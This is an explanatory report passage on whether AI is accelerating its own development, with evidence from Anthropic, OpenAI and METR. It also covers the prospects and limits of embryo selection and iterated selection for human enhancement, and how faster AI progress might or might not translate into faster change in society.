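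A March 2026 poll asked 130 research staff about projects they would have worked on even without AI. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

### Experiments and research judgement

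Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparisons between models are more reliable because they all started from the same code, and they show very rapid improvement at a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

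A more open-ended research project published the same month studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. It measured progress by how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. Teams of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent.

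The agents worked a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as many as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing. That is about $22 an hour, which is still cheap for research. The more serious reservations are that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. An automated researcher whose methods work only on small models would run into the problem of scale described earlier.

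Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers chose a direction that turned out to be a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether Claude's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion won only about 20 per cent. The first result shows that models are improving, but not that their judgement is better than the staff's. The score on moments picked at random is unknown.

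Chan and colleagues cite a later Anthropic figure that covers whole pieces of work. The company reported that the share of its research and development done autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This is the closest thing to a direct measure of automation, but the share can also grow when AI does additional work rather than taking over work from people. If people kept doing 99 units of work, 35 units of additional AI work would be enough to bring the AI share to 26 per cent.

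### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, measures how long AI agents run in the company's research organisation. Before June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people there worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000.

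An agent-workday measures how long an agent runs. Eight hours of running time count the same whether the agent solves a problem that would take a person an hour or one that would take a week, so the figure of 3.1 does not mean that OpenAI has quadrupled its research staff.

Researchers who ran experiments also ran more of them on average than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had grown a great deal too. Agents succeeded more often at tasks of every length, although people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says the overall pace of progress probably won't match these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

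OpenAI nevertheless believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028.

### How long a task AI can finish

One measure from outside the companies is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore fails half of its 12-hour tasks, though Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at an 80 per cent success rate.

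*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on a later update, puts the doubling time of recent models' time horizon at about three and a half months, half of what METR first measured. At that rate, the horizon grows roughly tenfold a year instead of a little over threefold.

METR found that Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, near the longest METR could measure without new tasks. A model that can do two days of work and one that can do two weeks might therefore score much the same. The time horizon also covers mainly software tasks, on which developers have concentrated their training. Chan and colleagues point out that success on such benchmarks doesn't always carry over to real work. A project's maintainers would often reject code that passes a benchmark's tests.

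### Trials and self-reports

In a controlled trial in early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks from their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

That result is too old to describe the tools of 2026, but it still shows how far developers can misjudge AI's effect on their speed. They thought tasks had taken 20 per cent less time with AI when they had taken 19 per cent more, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would lower the median answer in Anthropic's poll from 4 to about 2.7.

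In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, but neither estimate clearly excluded zero. As the tools become more useful, it is harder to recruit developers willing to work without them, and many participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the trial likely understated the gain.

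In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and judged that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In its own usage survey that month, METR (2026) found it difficult to say how far such answers overstate the gains. It still recommended that AI companies run better surveys, since surveys are cheap and can cover questions that trials can't.

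By October, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model were reporting that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure comes partly from informal Slack polls, which METR regarded as very weak evidence.

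### From faster work to faster progress

Even a correct productivity figure would not measure the speed of AI progress. If writing code is a third of the work of producing a new model, doing that part eight times as fast makes the whole job only 1.4 times as fast, by the formula in the section on fixed inputs. At Anthropic, once Claude was producing more code, human review became a new bottleneck, and staff came up with far more ideas than the company could pursue.

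Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take a roughly 40-fold gain, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood is very sceptical of this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It thinks a 40-fold speed-up of labour would do much more than double the pace, and guesses that about fivefold would be enough.

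If each doubling of labour speed multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor, a true fourfold gain in labour speed makes progress 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess, but only 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's. A twelvefold gain makes it 2.9 times as fast on Redwood's guess and 1.6 times on Anthropic's. The disagreement is about how well thinking can replace experiments, and data from four AI companies did not settle it.

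### Has progress itself accelerated?

A better approach is to measure the pace of progress directly, as METR tried to do at Anthropic. METR staff worked there from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 people and examined confidential data, including the scores of unreleased models. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

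The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports results from several analyses of the index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
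| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the result depends a good deal on the analysis. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

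METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it includes newer models that the company had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that the internal models show the gains did not all come from a single jump at Mythos Preview, although someone who saw only the public models could conclude that they did. Few people had expected a speed-up this large. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

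A faster rise in scores does not by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of training by trial and error. New training methods can therefore speed up progress as much as METR's estimate implies, without automated research.

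Another possible cause is computing power. When Mythos Preview appeared, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large and unrepeatable increase in training might explain the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR calls this guess very uncertain.

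That guess allows a rough check on the staff estimates. If progress runs at twice its old pace and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI it would run at about 1.2 times the old pace, so AI speeds it up about 1.7-fold. That speedup would require true productivity to rise about 3.3-fold under Redwood's guess and about 15-fold under Anthropic's. The staff's answer of 12 falls between the two, so either the staff overestimated the gain or faster labour converts poorly into progress.

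None of this isolates progress in algorithms, which a software intelligence explosion depends on. In the public data, scores rose faster while the growth of training compute did not speed up, so something else must have improved. Better algorithms are the obvious candidate, but better training data could have the same effect. METR saw internal records of algorithmic efficiency, but before the assessment came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

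The index also mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers have not focused their training on that setting, and the data from before reasoning models may also be too sparse to reveal a change.

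Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning sign. SiliconANGLE reported that in August 2026 the company believed it had not reached that point, but was less confident of this than before. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of Anthropic's risk report put the central estimate just below a doubling, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

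Doubling the pace is a large change, but a one-time gain from better tools could also cause it. One year of data cannot show whether each round of improvement speeds up the next. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

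### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about how they thought automation would go, held in August and September 2025, before most of these figures existed. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then handles parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about what comes next, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

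Company researchers see more of the internal evidence, but they work for firms that profit from the belief that AI will soon be far more capable. The sample was not representative of either group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through publications and workshops on closely related topics.

Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The first expectation has held up well. By October 2026, Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models in four months. Publicly available models are therefore a poor guide to how far the automation of AI research has gone.

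In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd reads Anthropic's internal data as pointing to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to nearly full automation by the end of that year. Such data constrain the dates only loosely. If the rise from 1 to 26 per cent is extended in a straight line, it reaches 100 per cent in about November 2027, but an S-curve through the same two points passes 90 per cent as early as January 2027. Neither extrapolation allows for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder than the first.

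The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil argued for much later dates in a 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. Erdil wrote that research effort alone would not be enough, because AI progress also needs computing power for experiments and because AI still lacked many abilities that ordinary jobs require.

That caution still has support where research depends on experiments that only work at full scale or on choosing what to study, since Anthropic and OpenAI both report that people still set the direction of research. But METR found that progress has roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the strongest version of that caution.

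## Human enhancement: selection and editing across biological generations

I. J. Good thought that specially bred people might continue explosive progress if machine intelligence turned out to be limited. Embryo selection is the closest thing to this today. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) typically gets about five usable embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The couple then chooses the embryo with the best score. Fertility clinics do not offer this as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a literature review.

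### One round of selection

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points.

| Selection | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
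| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, five rounds in a row | under 65 |
| Best of 10, ten rounds in a row | under 130 |

The assumed spread of 7.5 IQ points is generous, because selection can only use the differences that a score predicts. About half of the genetic variation in a population appears among siblings, so a predicted spread of 7.5 points requires a score that explains half of all variation in IQ. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) calls 7.5 conservative because the IQs of real siblings differ by at least that much, but those differences include ones that a score does not predict.

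Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a real polygenic score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. They simulated embryos by combining the genomes of young Greek men (the parents' sex does not affect the calculation). In the simulations, selecting the top-scoring embryo out of ten gained about 3 IQ points on average, and selecting from five gained about 2.5.

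Differences in the score's accuracy account for nearly all of the gap between 11.5 points and 3. The gain is proportional to the square root of the share of variation the score explains, so replacing 50 per cent with 4.3 per cent in Shulman and Bostrom's calculation lowers 11.5 to 3.4. A score that explained four times as much would double the gain, to about 6 points. Extra embryos help less, and Karavani and colleagues calculate that 1,000 would give only 1.7 times the gain of ten, though their formula is approximate and the exact ratio is 2.1, as in the table.

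Nobody knows how accurate polygenic scores for IQ can become. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that current scores explain 4.9 per cent of the variation in IQ within families, and takes 14 per cent as the maximum, based on a large study of siblings. At that maximum, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 6 IQ points. Karavani and colleagues assume that genes account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in IQ. If that is right, and a score could capture all of it, Shulman and Bostrom's figures would be too low.

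Real patients would gain less than any of these figures, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, estimated gains of 0.4 and 0.7 points for two groups of IVF patients after allowing for such losses, using the scores available in 2016.

The result for any one couple can also differ widely from the average. Karavani and colleagues considered a favourable case in which the score explains 15 per cent of the variation in IQ and average parents choose from ten embryos. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95 per cent range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of having a below-average IQ. They also studied 28 large families with adult children. In most of them, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

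### Repeating the selection in the laboratory

Iterated embryo selection would repeat selection without waiting for anyone to be born. Scientists would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them and turn those cells into eggs and sperm. They would then combine eggs and sperm from different embryos to make new embryos, and start again. Shulman first described the method in its current form in 2009, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. In an abstract reproduced in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, the bioethicist Robert Sparrow calls it "in vitro eugenics" and expects that it could let scientists produce several human generations in the laboratory.

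Ten rounds of selection among ten embryos each can achieve far more than one round among 100. Sibling embryos can only combine variants from their two parents, and the best of 100 is not much better than the best of ten. In repeated selection, the chosen embryos become the parents of the next batch, which then starts from a higher average and can combine variants from many donors.

The gains shrink as selection uses up the variation among the donors. Intense selection brings larger gains at first but also discards useful variants by accident. Inbreeding is another problem, which Shulman and Bostrom would avoid by starting with many donors or by using some of the selection to remove harmful recessive variants. Either way, the final embryos would be less closely related to the people who raise them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* adds that crossing them with the intended parents' cells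 would restore the genetic relationship but undo most of the gains.

The limits of 65 and 130 points in the table also assume the generous score. At 3 points a round, ten rounds would add at most 30. A 130-point gain would be meaningless on the IQ scale, because IQ compares people with one another. On a normal distribution, we would not expect anyone who has ever lived to score 230, and no test could distinguish that score from 200.

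### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Iterated selection needs mature human eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, and by late 2026 nobody had shown they could make both. Healthy mice have been born from laboratory-grown eggs, though.

In June 2026 Conception, a company in Berkeley, announced that it had made the first early human eggs from stem cells. *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells* (Raj, 2026) reports that its researchers turned blood cells into stem cells and used those to grow miniature ovaries containing the eggs. The company can grow thousands of these ovaries at a time. But the eggs are immature, and the company's chief executive said that clinical trials were still far off and would depend on evidence of safety.

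A team in Oregon produced embryos by another route. They replaced the nucleus of a human egg with that of a skin cell, then made the resulting cell discard half of its 46 chromosomes so that a sperm could supply the other half. Observador's *Cientistas avançam no tratamento da infertilidade criando óvulos artificiais* (2025) reports that about ten of the eggs grew into embryos that lasted several days. The embryos had numerous abnormalities, and one of the researchers expected patients to wait at least ten years. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would be awkward for iterated selection because every new egg uses up an existing one.

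Researchers have not yet grown mature human sperm from stem cells either. A University of Pennsylvania team combined human stem cells with supporting cells from mouse testes and transplanted the result into live mice. According to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*, some of the cells began meiosis, the division that leads to sperm, but none could mature fully. Companies have nevertheless started to talk about products, which Delange (2026) considers premature in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*.

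According to the EA Forum account, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave 2033 as their median date for the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm. Iterated selection would still require much more than one healthy birth, since any damage to the cells in one round passes into the next. Prospective parents may also not want it. In surveys, between 13 and 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, although Shulman and Bostrom point out that approval of IVF was similarly low until the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

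### The childhood that selection cannot skip

Shulman and Bostrom suppose that laboratory-grown eggs and sperm could mature in six months or less. Ten rounds of selection would then take five years or less. Ten generations of ordinary reproduction, at 25 years each, would take 250 years, at least 50 times as long.

This closely resembles the shrinking generation times of self-improving machines, except that an embryo cannot devise improvements. A new AI model can start work on its successor as soon as its training ends, but an embryo must first be carried through pregnancy, and the child must then grow up and learn enough biology to reach the frontier of the field. The table allows nine months for pregnancy and 25 years for the rest.

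| Rounds of selection | By ordinary reproduction | In the laboratory | Until the enhanced people can work on the next enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 years | 6 months | 26 years |
| 10 | 250 years | 5 years | 31 years |
| 20 | 500 years | 10 years | 36 years |

The last column gives the generation time that matters for self-enhancement. Each additional round raises the gain per generation but also makes the generation longer. Even if faster laboratories cut a round from six months to a week, the ten-round cycle would fall only from 31 years to 26. Exceptionally able people might start research at 18, which would shorten the 31-year cycle to 24 years. AI developers may also face a minimum generation time, but theirs is probably weeks or months, whereas a century has room for only three complete 31-year human cycles.

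Each cycle could bring a large gain, so the process might still accelerate if enhanced people were proportionately better at designing enhancements, as the proportionality thesis requires. But finding out would take most of a century. In the meantime, unenhanced researchers would keep improving the technique, which is useful but isn't self-enhancement.

After each laboratory round, scientists can measure the new embryos' score, but they cannot measure the trait it is supposed to predict until the children are old enough to test. If the score is slightly wrong, ten rounds of selection will exaggerate the error before anyone can discover it.

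Enhanced people might also apply their ability to something with a shorter cycle than human generations, such as AI. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) raised this possibility but left open whether it would be good. A more intelligent population might be wiser and more likely to make AI safe. It might also speed up general AI research more than safety research, because general AI research is easier to divide among many people. Either effect would come late, since a child conceived in 2026 would finish the 25 years of growing up and training in about 2052.

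### Enhancing adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for a new generation to grow up. Chalmers lists drugs, surgery, education and computer implants alongside genetic methods, and says people might also surround their brains with better and better tools. He accepts that any of these could start an intelligence explosion, because an enhanced person may find further methods that we can't.

Chalmers suspects, however, that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best a first stage. Biological processing is slow, and the brain's architecture may limit what it can think about, however much help it has. Past some point, people would either replace the core or design new systems from scratch. The argument about speed is the stronger one, because a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, whereas a chip switches billions of times. The limit on architecture is a conjecture,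 and Chalmers presents it only as a possibility. Neither argument establishes how far people could get before reaching the limit, and a first stage that produced much better AI researchers would matter a great deal even if enhancement went no further.

Vinge was more hopeful about what he called intelligence amplification. He thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. It should be easier to build on what we are than to work out what that is and then reproduce all of it in machines. He also thought amplification was already happening, mostly unnoticed. In 1993, he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

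Most of Vernor Vinge's proposals were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, decision software that people could guide as well as consult, and networks that made a group more effective than its individual members. He expected most from the internet, which he thought might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

This kind of amplification has a short generation time, since a programmer can start using a better tool the day it comes out. Anthropic's engineers working with Claude are a fair example of what Vinge had in mind. But the person on the team does not get faster, so once the tool does nearly everything else, the person's speed limits the team's. In chess, for example, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a 2005 online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, but programs have since become so strong that a human partner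 adds little.

Direct links to the brain might tie person and machine more closely. Vinge estimated that a connection through the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, but he recognized that adding such a channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder than taking one over. He suggested implanting electrodes in embryos while the brain was still developing, starting with animals. Using this method in people would again mean waiting for a child to grow up.

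Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be clearly safer than building AI, but he gave up that hope in the same essay. He wrote that amplified individuals could form a "rather sinister elite". He observed that people carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that started as human.

### Yesterday's child

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly instead of choosing among the variants its parents have. CRISPR lets scientists choose where in the genome to make a change. The first children with edited DNA were born in China in 2018, to widespread condemnation. Editing for intelligence is much harder than editing for a single-gene disease because each variant has a tiny effect. A noticeable gain would take many edits, and each edit risks damage elsewhere. Polygenic scores also don't distinguish the variants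 that cause a difference from those that are merely located near them in the genome.

Editing would therefore have to improve quickly to be worth much for enhancement. In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), Sparrow objects that such rapid progress would make every enhanced person obsolete. Children conceived in 2035 would have significantly better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and children conceived in 2040 would have better ones still. Because the most powerful edits have to be made in the embryo, nobody could upgrade their genes later in the way that a worker with outdated skills can retrain.

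He predicts that employers would want each cohort for a few years and then prefer the next, so people could expect their incomes and status to decline throughout their working lives. Parents would never find the right moment to conceive, since waiting another year would always mean a better-enhanced child. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, had already called this an "enhanced rat race". The later article adds that people would come to see themselves as manufactured goods, with each model better than the last. Refusing enhancement would not protect people, because their genes would be the most outdated.

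Sparrow does not claim that any of this is likely. He doubts that progress will be exponential and assumes it only because enthusiasts rely on it. He thinks that if editing improved slowly, the effect might be no worse than the familiar experience of being overtaken by younger colleagues.

Several replies challenge the assumption. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* calls rapid progress an empirical speculation and notes that the bioethicist Owen Schaefer disputes it in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*. Zuk, Kostick and Lázaro-Muñoz (2019), in *Could Genetic Enhancement Really Lead to Obsolescence?*, question the step from outdated modifications to obsolete people. Sparrow anticipates that objection. He says he doesn't believe people are only their genes, but maintains that they would still become the kind of thing that can go out of date.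 Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, agrees that nobody would want to age as fast as a smartphone, but replies that this is one drawback to weigh against the benefits of enhancement, which Sparrow also accepts.

Much of this dispute depends on the size of the gains. Suppose that scores became four times as accurate between two cohorts, so that the average gain from choosing among ten embryos rose from 3 points to 6. If IQs within each cohort still varied as much as they do today, a random member of the later cohort would have a higher IQ than a random member of the earlier one about 56 per cent of the time, a difference too small for employers to notice. If the gap between the cohorts' averages were 65 points, the figure would be 99.9 per cent, and Sparrow's fears would be reasonable. Obsolescence therefore requires something as powerful as iterated selection or editing on a very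 large scale.

It also requires editing to improve before the results of earlier edits are known. Sparrow himself lists the time it takes to learn whether an edit has worked among the main practical barriers to enhancement. When scientists edited embryos in 2035, the children edited as embryos in 2030 would be about four years old, too young to show how their edits had turned out. Larger genetic studies of ordinary adults could still improve the predictions every year, but they would include no one with the combinations of variants that the editors were trying to create.

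## From faster AI generations to faster change in society

An AI company can start using a better model on the day its training ends, but a new medicine still needs trials, a new machine needs a factory and a new law needs a majority. Forethought simulated bursts in which several years of AI progress happened in one year, but the simulations covered only AI. How much of that speed-up would reach everyday life depends on how long steps such as trials, factory construction and lawmaking take.

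### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The paper estimates that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability fell tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grew 2.5-fold. If companies used both gains to run more AI researchers, their number would grow 25-fold a year.

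The claim that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort compares percentage growth rates (2,400 per cent against 4), not amounts of research. AI's growth barely affects the total while AI does a tiny share of the work, but once AI contributes as much as people do, the total grows almost as fast as AI's part.

MacAskill and Moorhouse model how research effort produces technological progress with the same kind of equation as Bloom and colleagues, using parameters for the whole economy. Extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work (λ = 0.75), so making progress ten times as fast requires research effort to jump 21.5-fold at the start. Ideas also get harder to find (β = 2.4), so effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year, or 29-fold over the decade. Together, these increases multiply research effort by about 620. If effort instead rises steadily, without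 the initial jump, it has to double roughly every year, or increase about a thousandfold over the decade.

A cautious scenario begins when AI research effort matches the human total. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing and no software feedback loop occurs. Efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running models doubles annually, so research effort grows fivefold a year and about ten-million-fold in a decade. That growth would produce an estimated 300-plus years of progress.

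But research also requires physical work and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give thinking a weight of 70 per cent and the physical part a weight of 30 per cent, and hold the physical part fixed. A 620-fold increase in research effort then requires about 10,000 times as much thinking, only a thousandth of the amount available in the cautious scenario.

This correction assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If the elasticity is 0.5, with the same weights, even unlimited thinking raises research effort only 3.3-fold and the pace of progress only 2.5-fold. A century of progress would then take at least 40 years unless someone built more laboratories. The disagreement about experiments in AI research therefore also applies to technology as a whole, for which nobody has measured this elasticity.

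MacAskill and Moorhouse also tried an equation in which each extra researcher adds much less, because many experiments have to follow one another. With ten million times the effort, progress is about 13 times as fast by the end of the decade, but only about seven times as fast on average, which gives 70 years of progress in ten. This equation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They concede that their case is no longer clear if extra researchers add so little.

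They still think a century in a decade is more likely than not. AI researchers could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the rest. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and eventually robots could build them. Robots might become cheap as production grows, as solar panels did. The price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. But capacity took nearly half a century to double those 17 or so times, so solar power is better evidence that robots could become cheap than that they would do so quickly.

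### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly expects AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". The five to ten years begin when millions of copies of an AI system, each more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even then, he expects discoveries to come only about ten times as fast.

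In Amodei's account, five things limit the pace. Cells, animals and hardware work at their own speed. Some fields lack data, such as particle physics, which has more theories than its accelerators can test. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. People's laws and habits block or delay some shortcuts. Finally, physical laws set absolute limits. Amodei expects AI to get around some of these obstacles over time, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

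The tenfold estimate rests on Amodei's claim that about one major discovery a year, such as a new kind of microscope or CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

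That example is weaker than it looks, because researchers did not show experimentally what CRISPR does in bacteria until 2007. The editing tool followed five years later. A much cleverer scientist might have guessed CRISPR's function in bacteria earlier, but someone would still have had to test the guess.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are compatible, even though the first requires at least as high an average pace, because experiments can run in parallel but cannot all be shortened. Suppose a treatment needs five successive rounds of tests that take a year each. A thousand teams could produce a thousand treatments after five years, but none after one. The length of a round limits the speed of progress, as the minimum generation time does in AI development.

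Clinical trials can run faster than usual. Most new drugs work only slightly better than existing ones, so detecting the benefit takes large trials. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks that about a year per drug is compatible with the forecast. But the forecast also includes a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. No ten-year trial can show that people live that long, so doctors would have to rely on some measurable sign of ageing. Amodei recognises that this is perhaps the most important missing tool.

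Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He is less confident about their economic growth, because corruption and weak institutions are hard to fix with intelligence.

A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, objects that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stop improving at about the level of the best humans. In a footnote quoted there, Amodei accepts that AI will probably build still more powerful AI. He predicts that this will affect science less than people imagine, because by then factors other than intelligence will limit its pace. If so, an intelligence explosion could continue inside AI companies while medical progress hardly sped up.

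### Invention, products and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower transition. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate inventing AI methods from developing products that use them. Adoption follows when a person or company decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require companies to reorganise and governments to change laws. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their argument, quotes their prediction that the large effects on society will be "slow (on the timescale of decades)".

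Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that the prediction does not depend on AI progress stalling. They expect effects to be gradual even if AI keeps improving rapidly, because many of the obstacles are outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

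In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan wrote that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. This raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to saving a quarter of those hours. These figures predate the AI agents of 2026, but they illustrate that the number of users is a poor measure of economic effects.

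Habits can also change abruptly. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's reasoning models for nearly a year after their release. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The delay had looked like a limit on human learning, but better product design removed it in a day. Anthropic's engineers came to have Claude write most of their code within about 15 months. They adopted it quickly because they had built the tool themselves and needed nobody else's permission.

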